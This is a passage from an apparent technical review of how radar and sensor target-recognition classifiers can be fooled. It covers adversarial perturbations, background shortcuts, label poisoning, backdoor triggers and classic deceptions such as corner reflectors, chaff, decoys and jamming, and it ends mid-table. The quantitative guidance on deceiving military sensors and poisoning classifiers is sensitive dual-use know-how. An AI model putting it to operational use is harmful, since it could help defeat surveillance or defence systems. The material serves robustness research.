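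Success rates also varied widely between vehicles, which the averages do not show. In the same test, the pattern fooled the eight networks on 78% to 100% of images of the 2S1 self-propelled gun. It fooled seven of them on at most 24% of images of the T-72 tank, so it would have been of little use to an adversary trying to conceal T-72s. Most wrong answers were "BMP2", an armoured personnel carrier, or "T72", and images of these two vehicles were also hard to attack.

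These errors are probably excess error. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 16 grey levels can make two images identical only if no pixel differs by more than 32 levels between them. Two different vehicles have bright reflections in different places, so their images will nearly always differ by more than 32 levels in at least one pixel. The irreducible error for the recorded images is therefore close to zero. It could be higher for the full range of images a radar might produce, as it was for photographs in Pydi and Jog's study.

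### Are radar images easier to attack than photographs?

Xu and colleagues report that adversarial examples made from SAR images tend to transfer better than those made from optical images, and take this as a sign that SAR models are easier to attack. They cite *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which tested four attack methods on eight networks and six datasets, some optical and some SAR. The fooling rate exceeded 98% in all 48 combinations of network and dataset, so direct attacks left little room for SAR models to do worse than optical ones.

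The claim therefore depends on how well attacks transfer between networks. Chen and colleagues report an average fooling rate of 76.01% for SAR, apparently for attacks built on one network and tried on others. But attacks on optical images can transfer at least as well. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) describes patterns that fooled networks other than the one they were built on 72% to 93% of the time, apparently on optical scenes. The universal attack on MSTAR had a lower rate, 64.6%, but that attacker had no access to the attacked networks' training data.

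Zhang and colleagues argue that SAR images contain so little information that an effective attack often needs more visible changes than it would in a photograph, but they did not attack photographs for comparison. If they are right, part of the difference in transfer could come from the size of the changes, because larger changes fool more models. In the universal study, the fooling rate on ResNet50 rose from 32.5% to 81.4% as the permitted change grew.

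Chen and colleagues used the same networks on both kinds of image, but their datasets differed in resolution and content as well as sensor. MSTAR also has few training images and only ten classes, which may lead different networks to learn the same shortcuts. The datasets may therefore explain the higher transfer, and it is too early to attribute it to radar.

### Why one attack fools many models

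In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers to the data. They define a feature as a number *f*(*x*) calculated from the image *x*. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning that it helps to predict the class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Many features are useful but not robust. In the earlier example with one strong pixel and 64 weak ones, each weak pixel helped to separate the classes, but a shift of 0.2 was enough to cancel its contribution.

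Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network learns to use any such features in its training data. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same features, so a change that reverses a feature for one network is likely to reverse it for the other.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a wrong label at random, altered the image slightly until a trained network gave that label, and stored the image under it. A picture that a person would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these altered pictures. It correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The small alterations must have carried real information about the classes, because nothing else in the pictures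 matched the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the types of network that learned most from such pictures were fooled most often by transferred attacks.

The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. In a published reply, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer and contained no such information, and argued that some are faults of one model. The narrow strips in the worked example are this kind of fault, since nothing would cause a second model to have its strips in the same place.

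Ilyas and colleagues did not test radar images, but several results on SAR fit their account. Chen and colleagues found that altered images of a given class ended up in the same few wrong classes regardless of the network or the attack, whereas independent faults would have scattered them. Peng and colleagues concluded that their universal patterns activate spurious features, which combine with the features of the original image to support a few dominant labels. Xu and colleagues report that attacks built on neural networks are less effective against older kinds of classifier, although attacks designed for those classifiers can still succeed. The weaker effect would make sense if the older classifiers use different features.

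An attack that fools many models does not necessarily exploit the physics of the sensor. Eight networks trained on the same MSTAR radar images may all rely on the same background or faint texture, so one pattern can mislead them all without changing the vehicle's echo. All eight would also fail if the measurement no longer separated the classes. Other tests are therefore needed to determine why an attack transfers between models.

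### Training on attacked images

The most widely used defence, adversarial training, teaches the network with attacked images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as a search for the weights θ that minimise

average of max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with no pixel of δ larger than *e*

For each batch of training images, the software runs an attack such as PGD to approximate the maximum loss. It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about eleven times as much computation, because every step requires its own gradient.

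Zhang and colleagues tried adversarial training on ResNet, one of their eight MSTAR networks. They compared it with randomised smoothing, which combines the model's predictions for several noisy copies of an image, and with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign method | 64.5% | 45.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% |
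| PGD | 79.1% | 48.3% | 77.0% | 46.2% |
| Warping | 81.7% | 63.0% | 79.7% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training cut PGD's success rate by 31 percentage points. The data had not changed, so if the search for attacks was equally thorough before and after, about 31 points of the original error came from weakness in the model. The remaining 48% could also be excess error that this training failed to remove. Warping's success rate fell by only 19 points, probably because the network had been trained on changes in brightness, not shifts in position. Compression appears to work as well as adversarial training against PGD, but an attacker who knew about it could include it in the gradient calculation. It did little against warping, which leaves less fine detail for compression to discard.

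The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Madry and colleagues found that a large network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, this happens because the training stops the network from using features that are useful but easy to alter. The rule that used only the strong pixel in the earlier example lost accuracy in the same way. Xu and colleagues also describe significant losses of accuracy in remote sensing, and mention attempts to reduce them by adding unlabelled images to the training. Zhang and colleagues give only fooling rates for their hardened ResNet, so their results don't show how the defence affects accuracy on unaltered MSTAR images.

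A defender can also try to detect attacked images. Xu and colleagues describe one method that sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, because the wrong answers cluster in a few classes. An image is treated as suspect if its score does not pass the threshold for its class. This method does not require retraining the classifier, but an attacker who knows the thresholds can aim for a score that passes.

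### The assumption of access to the data

In all these experiments, the attacker edits the finished image. Doing that to a real system would require access to the radar's processing chain or data link, and an adversary with that access might find it easier to replace the image or change the label. The fooling rates measure how fragile the classifiers are once someone has this access, not how likely anyone is to get it or what an adversary without it could achieve.

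Many of the altered images may also be ones that no real scene could produce. A reflector on the ground adds energy to certain pixels according to its shape, its position and the radar's flight path. It cannot brighten one pixel by 7 grey levels and darken the next, as a gradient attack may require across the whole image. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, make a similar objection to methods that model radar scattering but apply the model only to the finished image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their warping would be hard to produce physically, and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible method. Lemeire and colleagues restrict their attack to reflectors that someone could place in the scene.

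The limit on each pixel also does not reflect what a real adversary can do. Researchers took small values of *e* from work on photographs, where a human viewer should not notice the change. Someone with a jammer or a set of reflectors can make a few pixels far brighter than 16 grey levels allow, but has little control over the rest. A classifier may therefore withstand every change of up to 16 levels and still fail against one strong false echo. If it does fail within that limit, its adversaries may still be unable to make the required change.

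## Weaknesses that come from the training data

A network can also fail on an unedited image because it learned the wrong thing in training. Sometimes this is an accident of how researchers collected the training examples, and sometimes an adversary has tampered with them.

### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, and any pattern that separates the classes in the training images will help to do that. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hundred pictures of a tank on gravel and a hundred of a truck on a meadow. A network could label all 200 correctly from the ground alone, and would then be likely to call any vehicle on gravel a tank. Test pictures from the same two places would not reveal the mistake.

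MSTAR makes this error likely because the images of a given vehicle often share the same background. The scenes are all flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how it reflects radar. They compared each vehicle's average brightness with that of the clutter around it. In the training images, the BTR-70 personnel carrier is about three times as bright as its surroundings and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun about seven times. Each of the ten classes has nearly the same ratio in the test images as in the training images. Part of the difference between classes comes from the vehicles themselves, but it is unclear how much comes from the recording sites because, as Shaya notes, the details of the collection are not public.

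### Measuring the effect of the background

One way to test whether a network needs to see the vehicle is to remove it and train on what remains. Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using the clutter that training and test images share. Shaya repeated the test with ConvNeXt, blanking the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 training and test image. The network reached 73.3% accuracy from the remaining 16-pixel-wide frame, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya also rescaled the brightness using only the visible pixels, so that a bright vehicle would not darken the frame and provide a clue to its class. A network trained on only the central 64 × 64 pixels reached 98.5%, almost as much as the 99.1% for whole images. A high score therefore does not prove that a network uses the vehicle, even though the vehicle is enough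 to achieve one.

This experiment measures how much information the background contains, but not how much of it an ordinary network uses. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) trained a network on whole images, then blacked out parts of the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 27% with the vehicle hidden and to 33% with the clutter hidden. From the clutter alone, it recognised 70% of the BTR-70 images, none of the T-72s and 97% of the ZIL-131 trucks, though Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may default to "ZIL" when uncertain. These figures are hard to interpret because the network was not trained on blacked-out images.

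Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the clutter *C*, the vehicle *V* and the shadow *S*. Let *g* be the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and faint noise fills the rest. The clutter's contribution is

⅓[*g*(*C*) − *g*(none)] + ⅙[*g*(*C*,*V*) − *g*(*V*)] + ⅙[*g*(*C*,*S*) − *g*(*S*)] + ⅓[*g*(*C*,*V*,*S*) − *g*(*V*,*S*)]

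Each bracket is the gain from revealing the clutter, and the weights average this gain over every order in which the three regions could be revealed. Across eight networks, the clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. It contributed more than the vehicle in four of them, including ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had the highest test accuracy.

Li and colleagues then randomly rescaled the clutter so that the brightness ratio fell in the same range for every class, and retrained the networks. The clutter's share dropped from 36% to 7% in A-ConvNet, the smallest network, but only from 50% to 45% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, the largest. Large networks can apparently also recognise the texture of the clutter, which rescaling does not change.

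To test the networks on unfamiliar ground, Peng and colleagues replaced the clutter in MSTAR test images with clutter from larger scenes that the same radar had recorded. They also retrained each network on pairs of images, each made up of an original and a version showing the same vehicle and shadow against a black background or random noise. The training penalised differences between the network's internal responses to the two. The accuracies below are calculated from the drops in accuracy they report.

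| Network | Original images | New ground, ordinary training | New ground, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 97.9% | 50.3% | 97.1% |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 48.8% | 97.1% |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 41.7% | 96.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 23.4% | 90.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 33.2% | 94.1% |

Retraining recovered 47 to 69 percentage points of accuracy, although the new ground was not in the training data. At least that much of the original error was therefore excess error, so reliance on the background is a model weakness. Retraining lowered accuracy on the original images by at most 1.3 points. It did not remove the weakness completely, since brightening the clutter by about 40% still lowered the accuracy of three of the retrained networks by 17.5 to 21.5 points.

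An adversary might exploit this weakness simply by moving a vehicle to unfamiliar ground. The size of the accuracy drop in the field is less certain, because pasted images can have visible joins and do not reproduce radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground.

### Whether newer datasets reduce the effect

The standard test on ATRNet-STAR divides the images at random, so the same scenes appear in training and testing. With the vehicle replaced by a blank square, Shaya's network still reached 63.3% accuracy, 25 times the 2.5% expected from guessing. The vehicles are not always centred, so the position of the square could have helped, but a network that received only this position scored 5.2%.

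When the network saw only the background, its accuracy fell from 75.6% on the training scenes to 6.9% on new scenes. The background had become misleading, and hiding it raised accuracy on the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%. The network had reached 97% on whole images from the training scenes, so the background seems to explain only a small part of the failure. It may explain more than these figures suggest, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle only about 45, so much of the ground around the vehicle was still visible.

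SARATR-X, the model pretrained on radar images, had learned even more from the background. With the vehicles removed from the images, it scored about four points higher than ConvNeXt on ATRNet-STAR and six points higher on MSTAR. Shaya suggested that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images may teach a network to model terrain well, but did not test this.

A dataset can reduce the problem by using different backgrounds for training and testing. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) presented such a dataset, made with scale models in a laboratory, in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, partly because some methods had classified MSTAR images well with the targets hidden. In their later study, Belloni and colleagues reached 92.5% on it, compared with 98.2% on MSTAR with the same type of network. The change of background may not fully explain the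 lower score, because the models are mostly plastic and reflect radar less clearly than metal vehicles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* warns that SAMPLE, a newer dataset that pairs simulated and measured images, may have the same background problem as MSTAR.

The viewing angle can also become a false cue. Shaya trained networks on images from depression angles of 15° and 60° but left out the 60° images for ten of the 40 classes at a time. At 60°, the networks recognised 9.0% of images of the missing classes, compared with 22.4% when no class had training images at that angle. They assigned 89.5% of these images to classes they had seen at 60°, as if the angle itself were evidence for those classes. Classes with training images at 60° scored 68.6%, so much of the error on the missing classes probably comes from their lack of such images. A user who saw results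 only for classes with 60° training images would have no reason to suspect this weakness.

### Changing the labels

An adversary who can alter the training files can create such faults on purpose, which is called data poisoning. The simplest method is to change the labels but not the recordings. Dahme (2025) tested this method in *Poisoned Acoustics* on a small network that identifies vehicles by sound. The data consisted of about 9,600 recordings from street junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and 2.7% trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars and trained the network as usual. The network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test data as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

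The 48 recordings were only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks used for training. The other three quarters still had the correct label, so a network that could clearly distinguish trucks from cars should still have classified most trucks correctly. This network may have barely been able to tell them apart, since always answering "car" would have scored 84%. The figures are also inconsistent, because another run supposedly relabelled 192 trucks, more than the roughly 182 that were available for training according to Dahme. The result shows that a few wrong labels can ruin recognition of a rare class, but it is weak evidence of how many would be needed elsewhere.

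Relabelling the trucks does not change how they sound, so the recordings hold as much information as before. If the network could have recognised the trucks with correct labels, the added errors are excess errors and the weakness is in the model. Retraining on the same files would reproduce the weakness, so the defender has to correct the labels first.

### How much a rare class can lower overall accuracy

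Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, weighted by how common the classes are. Suppose that a class makes up a share *b* of the test data, and an attack lowers its accuracy from *p* to *q* without affecting the other classes. Overall accuracy then falls by

*b*(*p* − *q*) ≤ *b*

If poisoning affects only a class that makes up 3% of the test data, overall accuracy falls by at most three percentage points. For example, a network might correctly label 950 of 1,000 test recordings, including 27 of the 30 trucks. If poisoning makes it misclassify every truck, 923 correct answers remain, and accuracy falls from 95.0% to 92.3%. A user who looked only at overall accuracy might mistake this drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

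A three-point loss in overall accuracy can be large compared with normal variation, so the bound does not prove Dahme's conclusion that monitoring overall accuracy cannot detect an attack of this kind. On the standard MSTAR test, such a loss would mean about 96 mistakes on top of the usual 29. The bound also fails if the wrong labels cause errors in other classes. Checking each class separately is a much better safeguard, since accuracy on trucks would drop to zero in this example, but it works only if the adversary has not changed the test labels too.

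In Dahme's experiment, misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points if the original network recognised them well, yet the reported accuracy did not change. Perhaps the original network already misclassified many trucks as something other than cars, or random differences between training runs offset the drop.

### Planting a trigger

A planted trigger, or backdoor, causes errors only when the attacker wants them. The attacker chooses a target label, adds a mark such as a small patch to a few training images of other classes, and gives those images the target label. The defender then trains the network on the whole dataset as usual. As *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the content of the altered images contradicts their label, so the network relies on the patch to classify them. It learns to recognise ordinary images from the remaining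 examples. When the attacker later adds the patch to a new image, the network gives it the target label.

In a variant called clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the images but leaves their labels correct, which makes the tampering harder to find by checking labels. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes the two usual measures of success. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-bearing test images to which the model gives the target label, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

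Accuracy on clean data can stay high because a sufficiently flexible network can learn both the real classes and the trigger, according to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023). An ordinary test set does not contain the trigger, so it does not reveal the fault. Checking each class separately does not reveal it either, and even a common class can be affected without lowering measured accuracy.

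*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes early experiments by Gu and colleagues on handwritten digits. They altered 10% of the training data, and the trigger then worked more than 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues attacked a face recognition system using a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger. They succeeded more than 90% of the time after poisoning about 0.01% of the training data. Because the glasses are a physical trigger, an attacker who has poisoned the training data doesn't need access to the camera's images later.

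These results do not show how well a trigger would work against radar. A physical trigger for SAR would have to leave a recognisable mark in the image from many aspect angles, which is probably harder than wearing glasses in front of a camera. Dahme argues that poisoning also threatens radar and lidar classifiers but tested it only on sound. That study also tried a trigger, a bright square added to the image of each sound's frequencies. The network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the square, so the wrong labels alone caused the errors and the experiment did not demonstrate a working trigger.

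A planted trigger is a model weakness as long as the rest of the measurement still identifies the target, because a better rule would ignore the trigger. It resembles the narrow strips in the worked example, except that the attacker creates it rather than finding it. To detect tampering, Dahme proposes digitally signing a code calculated from all the recordings and labels. Any later change to the data would alter the code, but labels that were already wrong at signing would go undetected.

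### A trigger inside the sensor

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, placed the trigger in the sensor instead of the training data. They assume that an adversary can modify the sensor during design, manufacture, assembly or maintenance by changing the analog circuit that handles the signal before it becomes digital data. The modified sensor works normally until it receives a particular physical signal, such as a sound or a flash of laser light. It can then output a fixed false reading, output false readings that the attacker can vary, or stop working. A fixed false reading can continue after the signal ends, until someone resets or replaces the sensor.

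Wang and colleagues tested 14 sensors based on six physical principles, and the triggers worked more than 95% of the time on average. Before activation, the sensors behaved over 97% like unmodified ones, and their drift, noise and response time differed by less than 5% on average. Routine tests could therefore miss the modification, just as a test on clean images misses a trigger in a network.

A poisoned network and a modified sensor circuit look alike to a user, since in both cases the system works in testing and fails when the attacker sends a signal. The poisoned network responds to its trigger in data from any sensor that records it. The modified circuit is a hardware weakness, because an unmodified sensor of the same design would record the target correctly. It sends false data to any network, and retraining cannot restore a measurement that the circuit has replaced with a constant.

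## Deceptions that work on any radar

An adversary can also falsify a radar's measurements without touching its circuits or its training data. A radar records whatever energy at its working frequency reaches the antenna, and armed forces were adding to, weakening and imitating that energy decades before anyone trained a neural network to recognise targets. Their methods exploit limits of the measurement, such as the radar's resolution or the noise in its receiver, so they can mislead a human operator as well as a program.

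### Corner reflectors

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles to one another, like the inside corner of a box. Each plate reverses one component of an incoming wave's direction, so a wave that bounces off all three travels straight back to the radar. Doerry (2008), in *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing*, gives the peak cross section of a reflector with square plates of edge *a*:

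σ = 12π*a*⁴ / λ²

This follows from the formula for a flat plate, 4π*A*²/λ², with *A* = √3*a*². Viewed along its axis of symmetry, the reflector returns as much energy as a flat plate of that area facing the radar squarely. But a flat plate gives a strong return only when it faces the radar almost exactly, while the corner reflector's return stays above half its peak within a cone about 23° wide.

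*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, gives a cross section of 500 m² for a reflector one foot (0.305 m) wide, seen by a Ku-band radar (roughly 12 to 18 GHz). The cross section depends strongly on the wavelength and the shape of the plates. According to the formula, triangular plates give one ninth the cross section of square plates with the same inner edge.

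| Wavelength | Square plates | Triangular plates |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 cm (the MSTAR radar) | 330 m² | 37 m² |
| 2.5 cm (lowest Ku-band frequency) | 520 m² | 58 m² |
| 1.8 cm (Doerry's Ku-band example) | 1,000 m² | 110 m² |

RAND's figure therefore holds for square plates at a wavelength of about 2.55 cm, at the edge of the band. These values also assume a reflector in free space. Near the ground, a second reflection can strengthen or weaken the echo. For a triangular reflector above perfectly reflecting ground, Doerry calculates a gain of about 36% or a loss of about 30%, depending on differences of millimetres in path length.

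An object with a radar cross-section of 500 m² returns as much energy as a metal sphere 25 m across. In a radar image, weaker false peaks surround every strong point. Even if processing reduces the peaks around this object to a thousandth of the main peak's power, they look like objects of 0.5 m² and can hide the fainter parts of a vehicle. This masking requires no knowledge of the recognition software, although researchers have also arranged reflectors to mislead a particular network.

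Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how reflectors affect a network that locates and names vehicles. In an existing dataset that places MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes, they added a simulated reflector to the centre of each vehicle. The network's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for both locating and naming the vehicles, fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the network scored 56, so nearly all of the loss was avoidable.

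If reflectors appeared only on vehicles during training, the retrained network could have learned to find vehicles by looking for reflectors, though it would still have needed the vehicle's own echo to identify the type. The RAND team did not test reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle's whole signature. They expected that such reflectors could obscure a scene completely, which would be a sensing weakness, but noted that the bright spots would also draw attention to the location.

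### Chaff and decoys

Chaff is a cloud of thin metal or metal-coated strips that an aircraft releases to create a large false echo. The strips are half as long as the radar's wavelength, λ. *Chaff (countermeasure)* explains that strips of this length resonate with the radar wave and re-radiate it. Averaged over all orientations, one strip has a radar cross section of about 0.15λ².

The German Würzburg radar of the Second World War had a wavelength of about 54 cm, so a strip half that length, 27 cm, had an average cross section of about 0.04 m². British bombers dropped such strips under the code name Window, in bundles of 2,200, according to HistoryNet. If no strip shaded another, a bundle had a cross section of nearly 100 m².

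Chaff exploits a radar's limited resolution. With an uncompressed pulse lasting 2 microseconds, echoes from aircraft and foil within 300 m of each other along the line of sight merge into one. Operators still received the bombers' echoes but could not pick them out among the false ones.

The Royal Air Force first used Window over Hamburg in July 1943. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, it had held the strips back for fear that Germany would copy them, while Germany had abandoned the same idea for the same reason. HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched* credits Window with the low losses on the first night, when 12 of 791 British aircraft (1.5%) failed to return. But one night's losses cannot show how many aircraft the strips saved, because the route, the weather and surprise also mattered.

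German engineers soon added equipment to their radars to counter the strips. Modern radars can use the Doppler effect to separate chaff from aircraft because chaff quickly slows to the speed of the wind. At a wavelength of 54 cm, a bomber approaching at 160 mph shifts the echo's frequency by about 265 Hz, while strips drifting at 10 m/s shift it by 37 Hz. The radars of 1943 needed new equipment to detect this difference. An aircraft flying across the line of sight produces almost no shift, so this method can miss it.

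A decoy imitates a target. The American ADM-20 Quail, a decoy missile about 4 m long, had the same radar cross section as the B-52 bomber that carried it. That could be enough to deceive a radar that measured only position, speed and echo strength. At a resolution of 0.3 m, however, a B-52 viewed from the front would span about 160 cells of the range profile and a Quail about 13. If a classifier had this profile and still confused the two, the weakness would be in the model.

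### Absorbing materials and radar shadow

Absorbing materials weaken a target's echo by turning some of the radar's energy into heat. A classic design places a thin resistive sheet a quarter of a wavelength in front of a metal surface. The wave reflected from the metal travels half a wavelength further than the wave reflected from the sheet, so the two cancel. The cancellation works best near the wavelength the spacing was designed for, so a radar in another band may still receive a strong echo.

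Absorption makes the echo weaker relative to the noise. Suppose a coating removes 99% of the echo's power, and therefore 90% of its amplitude. In the worked example with readings centred on +2 and −2, the centres move to +0.2 and −0.2, and the lowest possible error rate rises from 2.3% to 42%. Averaging 100 independent readings would bring it back to 2.3%, so a radar with enough time can overcome the loss. Detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's cross section, so the same coating would reduce the range to about a third.

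A ground vehicle that absorbed all the radar energy reaching it would still cast a radar shadow, and that shadow is often enough to identify it. The RAND team also considered radar-absorbing paint too costly for ground vehicles.

A vehicle can also sit in the shadow of something larger. On level ground, a ridge 50 m high casts a shadow about 190 m long when the radar looks down at 15°. No pulse reaches a tank inside that shadow, so adding or removing the tank is a change in the kernel, meaning that it leaves the measurement the same and no software can detect it. A radar looking from the other side of the ridge could see the tank. Since the person hiding the tank can't choose where the radar flies, the RAND team did not consider shadow a dependable means of concealment.

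### Jamming with noise

A noise jammer transmits random energy at the radar's frequency. An echo travels out and back, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance, while the jamming travels one way and falls with the square. If an aircraft carrying a jammer doubles its distance from the radar, its echo drops to one sixteenth of its former power but its jamming only to one quarter. Jamming therefore hides the echo at long distances, but inside a certain distance, called the burn-through range, the echo is strong enough for the radar to detect.

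The jammer has to transmit on the radar's frequency. In February 1942, British paratroopers captured parts of a Würzburg radar at Bruneval on the French coast, from which engineers worked out how it operated. The Allies then adapted existing transmitters into Carpet, a jammer that broadcast noise on the frequencies of particular Würzburg radars. By the end of the war, most bombers of the US Eighth Air Force carried two. If a radar can switch frequency, the jammer has to follow it or spread its power over a wider band.

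Modern pulses make random noise even less effective. The receiver compresses only signals that match its own pulse, which strengthens an echo relative to noise by a factor of about *BT*, where *B* is the pulse's bandwidth and *T* its length. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a radar with a 320 MHz bandwidth and a 100-microsecond pulse, for which this factor is 32,000. A jammer that returns a copy of the pulse gets the same benefit as a real echo.

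### Delayed copies

A repeater jammer records the radar's pulse and sends it back. If the jammer is at distance *R*, the echo from its own position reaches the radar after a time 2*R*/*c*. If the jammer holds the pulse for an additional time τ, the copy arrives after

2*R*/*c* + τ = 2(*R* + *c*τ/2) / *c*

If a jammer at distance *R* sends back a copy of the radar's pulse after a delay τ, the copy arrives at the same moment as an echo from an object at distance *R* + *c*τ/2, where *c* is the speed of light. The radar therefore shows a false target *c*τ/2 behind the jammer, or 150 m for a delay of 1 microsecond. A small change in the copy's frequency also gives the false target an apparent speed.

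To create a false target closer to the radar than itself, the jammer must transmit before the radar's pulse reaches it. It can do so by predicting the next pulse from earlier ones, but only if the pulses follow a repeating pattern.

Placing a false vehicle in a SAR image is harder, because the radar combines many pulses from different positions. As the radar moves, the jammer has to adjust the phase of each copied pulse to match an echo from the false position. At 9.6 GHz, an error of 8 mm in the calculated distance reverses the phase, and errors that vary during the flight blur or displace the false target. The jammer therefore has to track the radar's movement closely, which the RAND team gives as one reason such techniques might fail.

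### The argument from a perfect copy

If a jammer could send signals to the antenna that had exactly the same distribution as a tank's echoes, the measurements would not separate real tanks from false ones, just as they would not for the perfect inflatable decoy. If real and false tanks were equally common, every rule *f* would be wrong half the time.

The argument holds however *f* works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a template matcher and a person looking at a screen. Zhang and colleagues at RAND make the same point in practical terms. They argue that an adversary able to insert false information anywhere in a SAR scene could fool both people and software, and would have no reason to settle for a pattern that fools only the software.

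The argument is stronger for creating false targets than for hiding real ones. A jammer adds energy, but the tank's own echo still reaches the radar unless the jammer cancels it with an inverted copy. If this copy has the right strength but a phase error φ, a fraction 2 sin(φ/2) of the echo's amplitude remains, or 17% for an error of 10°. At 9.6 GHz, a movement of less than half a millimetre causes that error. A tank has many reflecting points whose echoes change with the aspect angle, so cancelling them all is far harder than masking them with noise.

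### Where real copies fall short

In practice, a repeater's copy does not match a real echo in everything the radar can measure. The repeater records the radar's pulse, so to imitate a tank it has to combine many copies of that pulse, using the delays, strengths and phases of the tank's reflecting points at the current aspect angle. Digital memory also rounds each sample, which adds faint errors to the signal. Many repeaters alternate between listening and transmitting, so they capture only slices of the pulse. This method, called interrupted sampling, creates a regular pattern of false peaks that a real target would not produce.

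The radar can make copying harder by changing its waveform, the shape of its pulse. If successive pulses carry unrelated codes of 1,000 elements, a copy of an earlier pulse retains only about a thousandth of its power after the radar compresses it with the current code. A jammer that responds within the same pulse avoids this loss, but its false targets can appear only at its own distance or beyond. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions waveforms and filters designed against interrupted sampling, which can reduce the effect of that kind of jamming.

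A radar can also compare the polarisation of echoes. A metal surface reverses the relative sign of the horizontal and vertical parts of a wave at each bounce, so an ideal corner reflector, with three bounces, has a different polarisation response from the two-bounce corner between a vehicle's side and the ground. A radar that measures both polarisations can use this difference. A repeater with a single fixed polarisation cannot reproduce it, though one that handled both polarisations separately might.

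A receiver at a second location can help show whether a target is where it appears to be. For example, a jammer 10 km north of the radar that delays its copy of the signal by 10 microseconds creates a false target 11.5 km north of the radar. If a second receiver is 10 km east of the jammer, the signal travels 10 km to the jammer and another 10 km to this receiver, and the delay adds the equivalent of 3 km, for a total of 23 km. An echo from a real object at the false position would travel 21.6 km, arriving 4.6 microseconds earlier and from a different direction.

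To deceive both receivers, the jammer would have to send each one a different signal, which requires knowing where they are. A receiver that does not transmit is hard to locate. The perfect-copy argument still applies to the combined measurements, but the attacker has to match all of them at once. A well-equipped adversary that can deceive one radar may therefore fail against several.

### Recognising aircraft through jamming

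Even with a single radar, a jammed signal may still contain more information than an ordinary classifier uses. Sun and colleagues tested this on aircraft range profiles under interrupted-sampling jamming. A common remedy deletes the parts of the received signal that contain strong jamming. But the radar's frequency rises steadily during the pulse, so this also removes parts of the frequency band.

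If *y*(*t*) is the undisturbed profile, the gaps turn it into a sum of shifted copies:

*y*′(*t*) ∝ Σ *y*(*t* − *n*/*F*) · sinc(*n* *w*/*F*)

Here *F* is the spacing of the remaining frequency slices, *w* is their width, *n* runs over all integers, and sinc(*u*) = sin(π*u*)/(π*u*). If half the band is missing, the nearest ghost on each side has 64% of the main copy's amplitude. The deleted frequencies are lost, but the positions of the gaps, which are available to the radar, determine the pattern of ghosts.

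Sun and colleagues therefore calculated how a single ideal point would look after the same deletions. They gave their network this pattern along with the distorted profile so it could learn which peaks the deletions had caused. They trained it on 15 settings, one of them without jamming, and tested it on those settings and six new ones.

Zhao and colleagues mixed up to four kinds of jamming in one profile. Their network splits its internal representation into two branches and learns to reconstruct the target's profile in one and the jamming in the other. One classifier then identifies the aircraft, and another identifies the kinds of jamming present. The table compares each team's network with the most accurate of five others that team trained.

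| Test | Accuracy of the new network | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|
| Sun: 6 simulated aircraft, familiar jamming | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| Sun: 6 simulated aircraft, new jamming | 84.3% | 74.8% |
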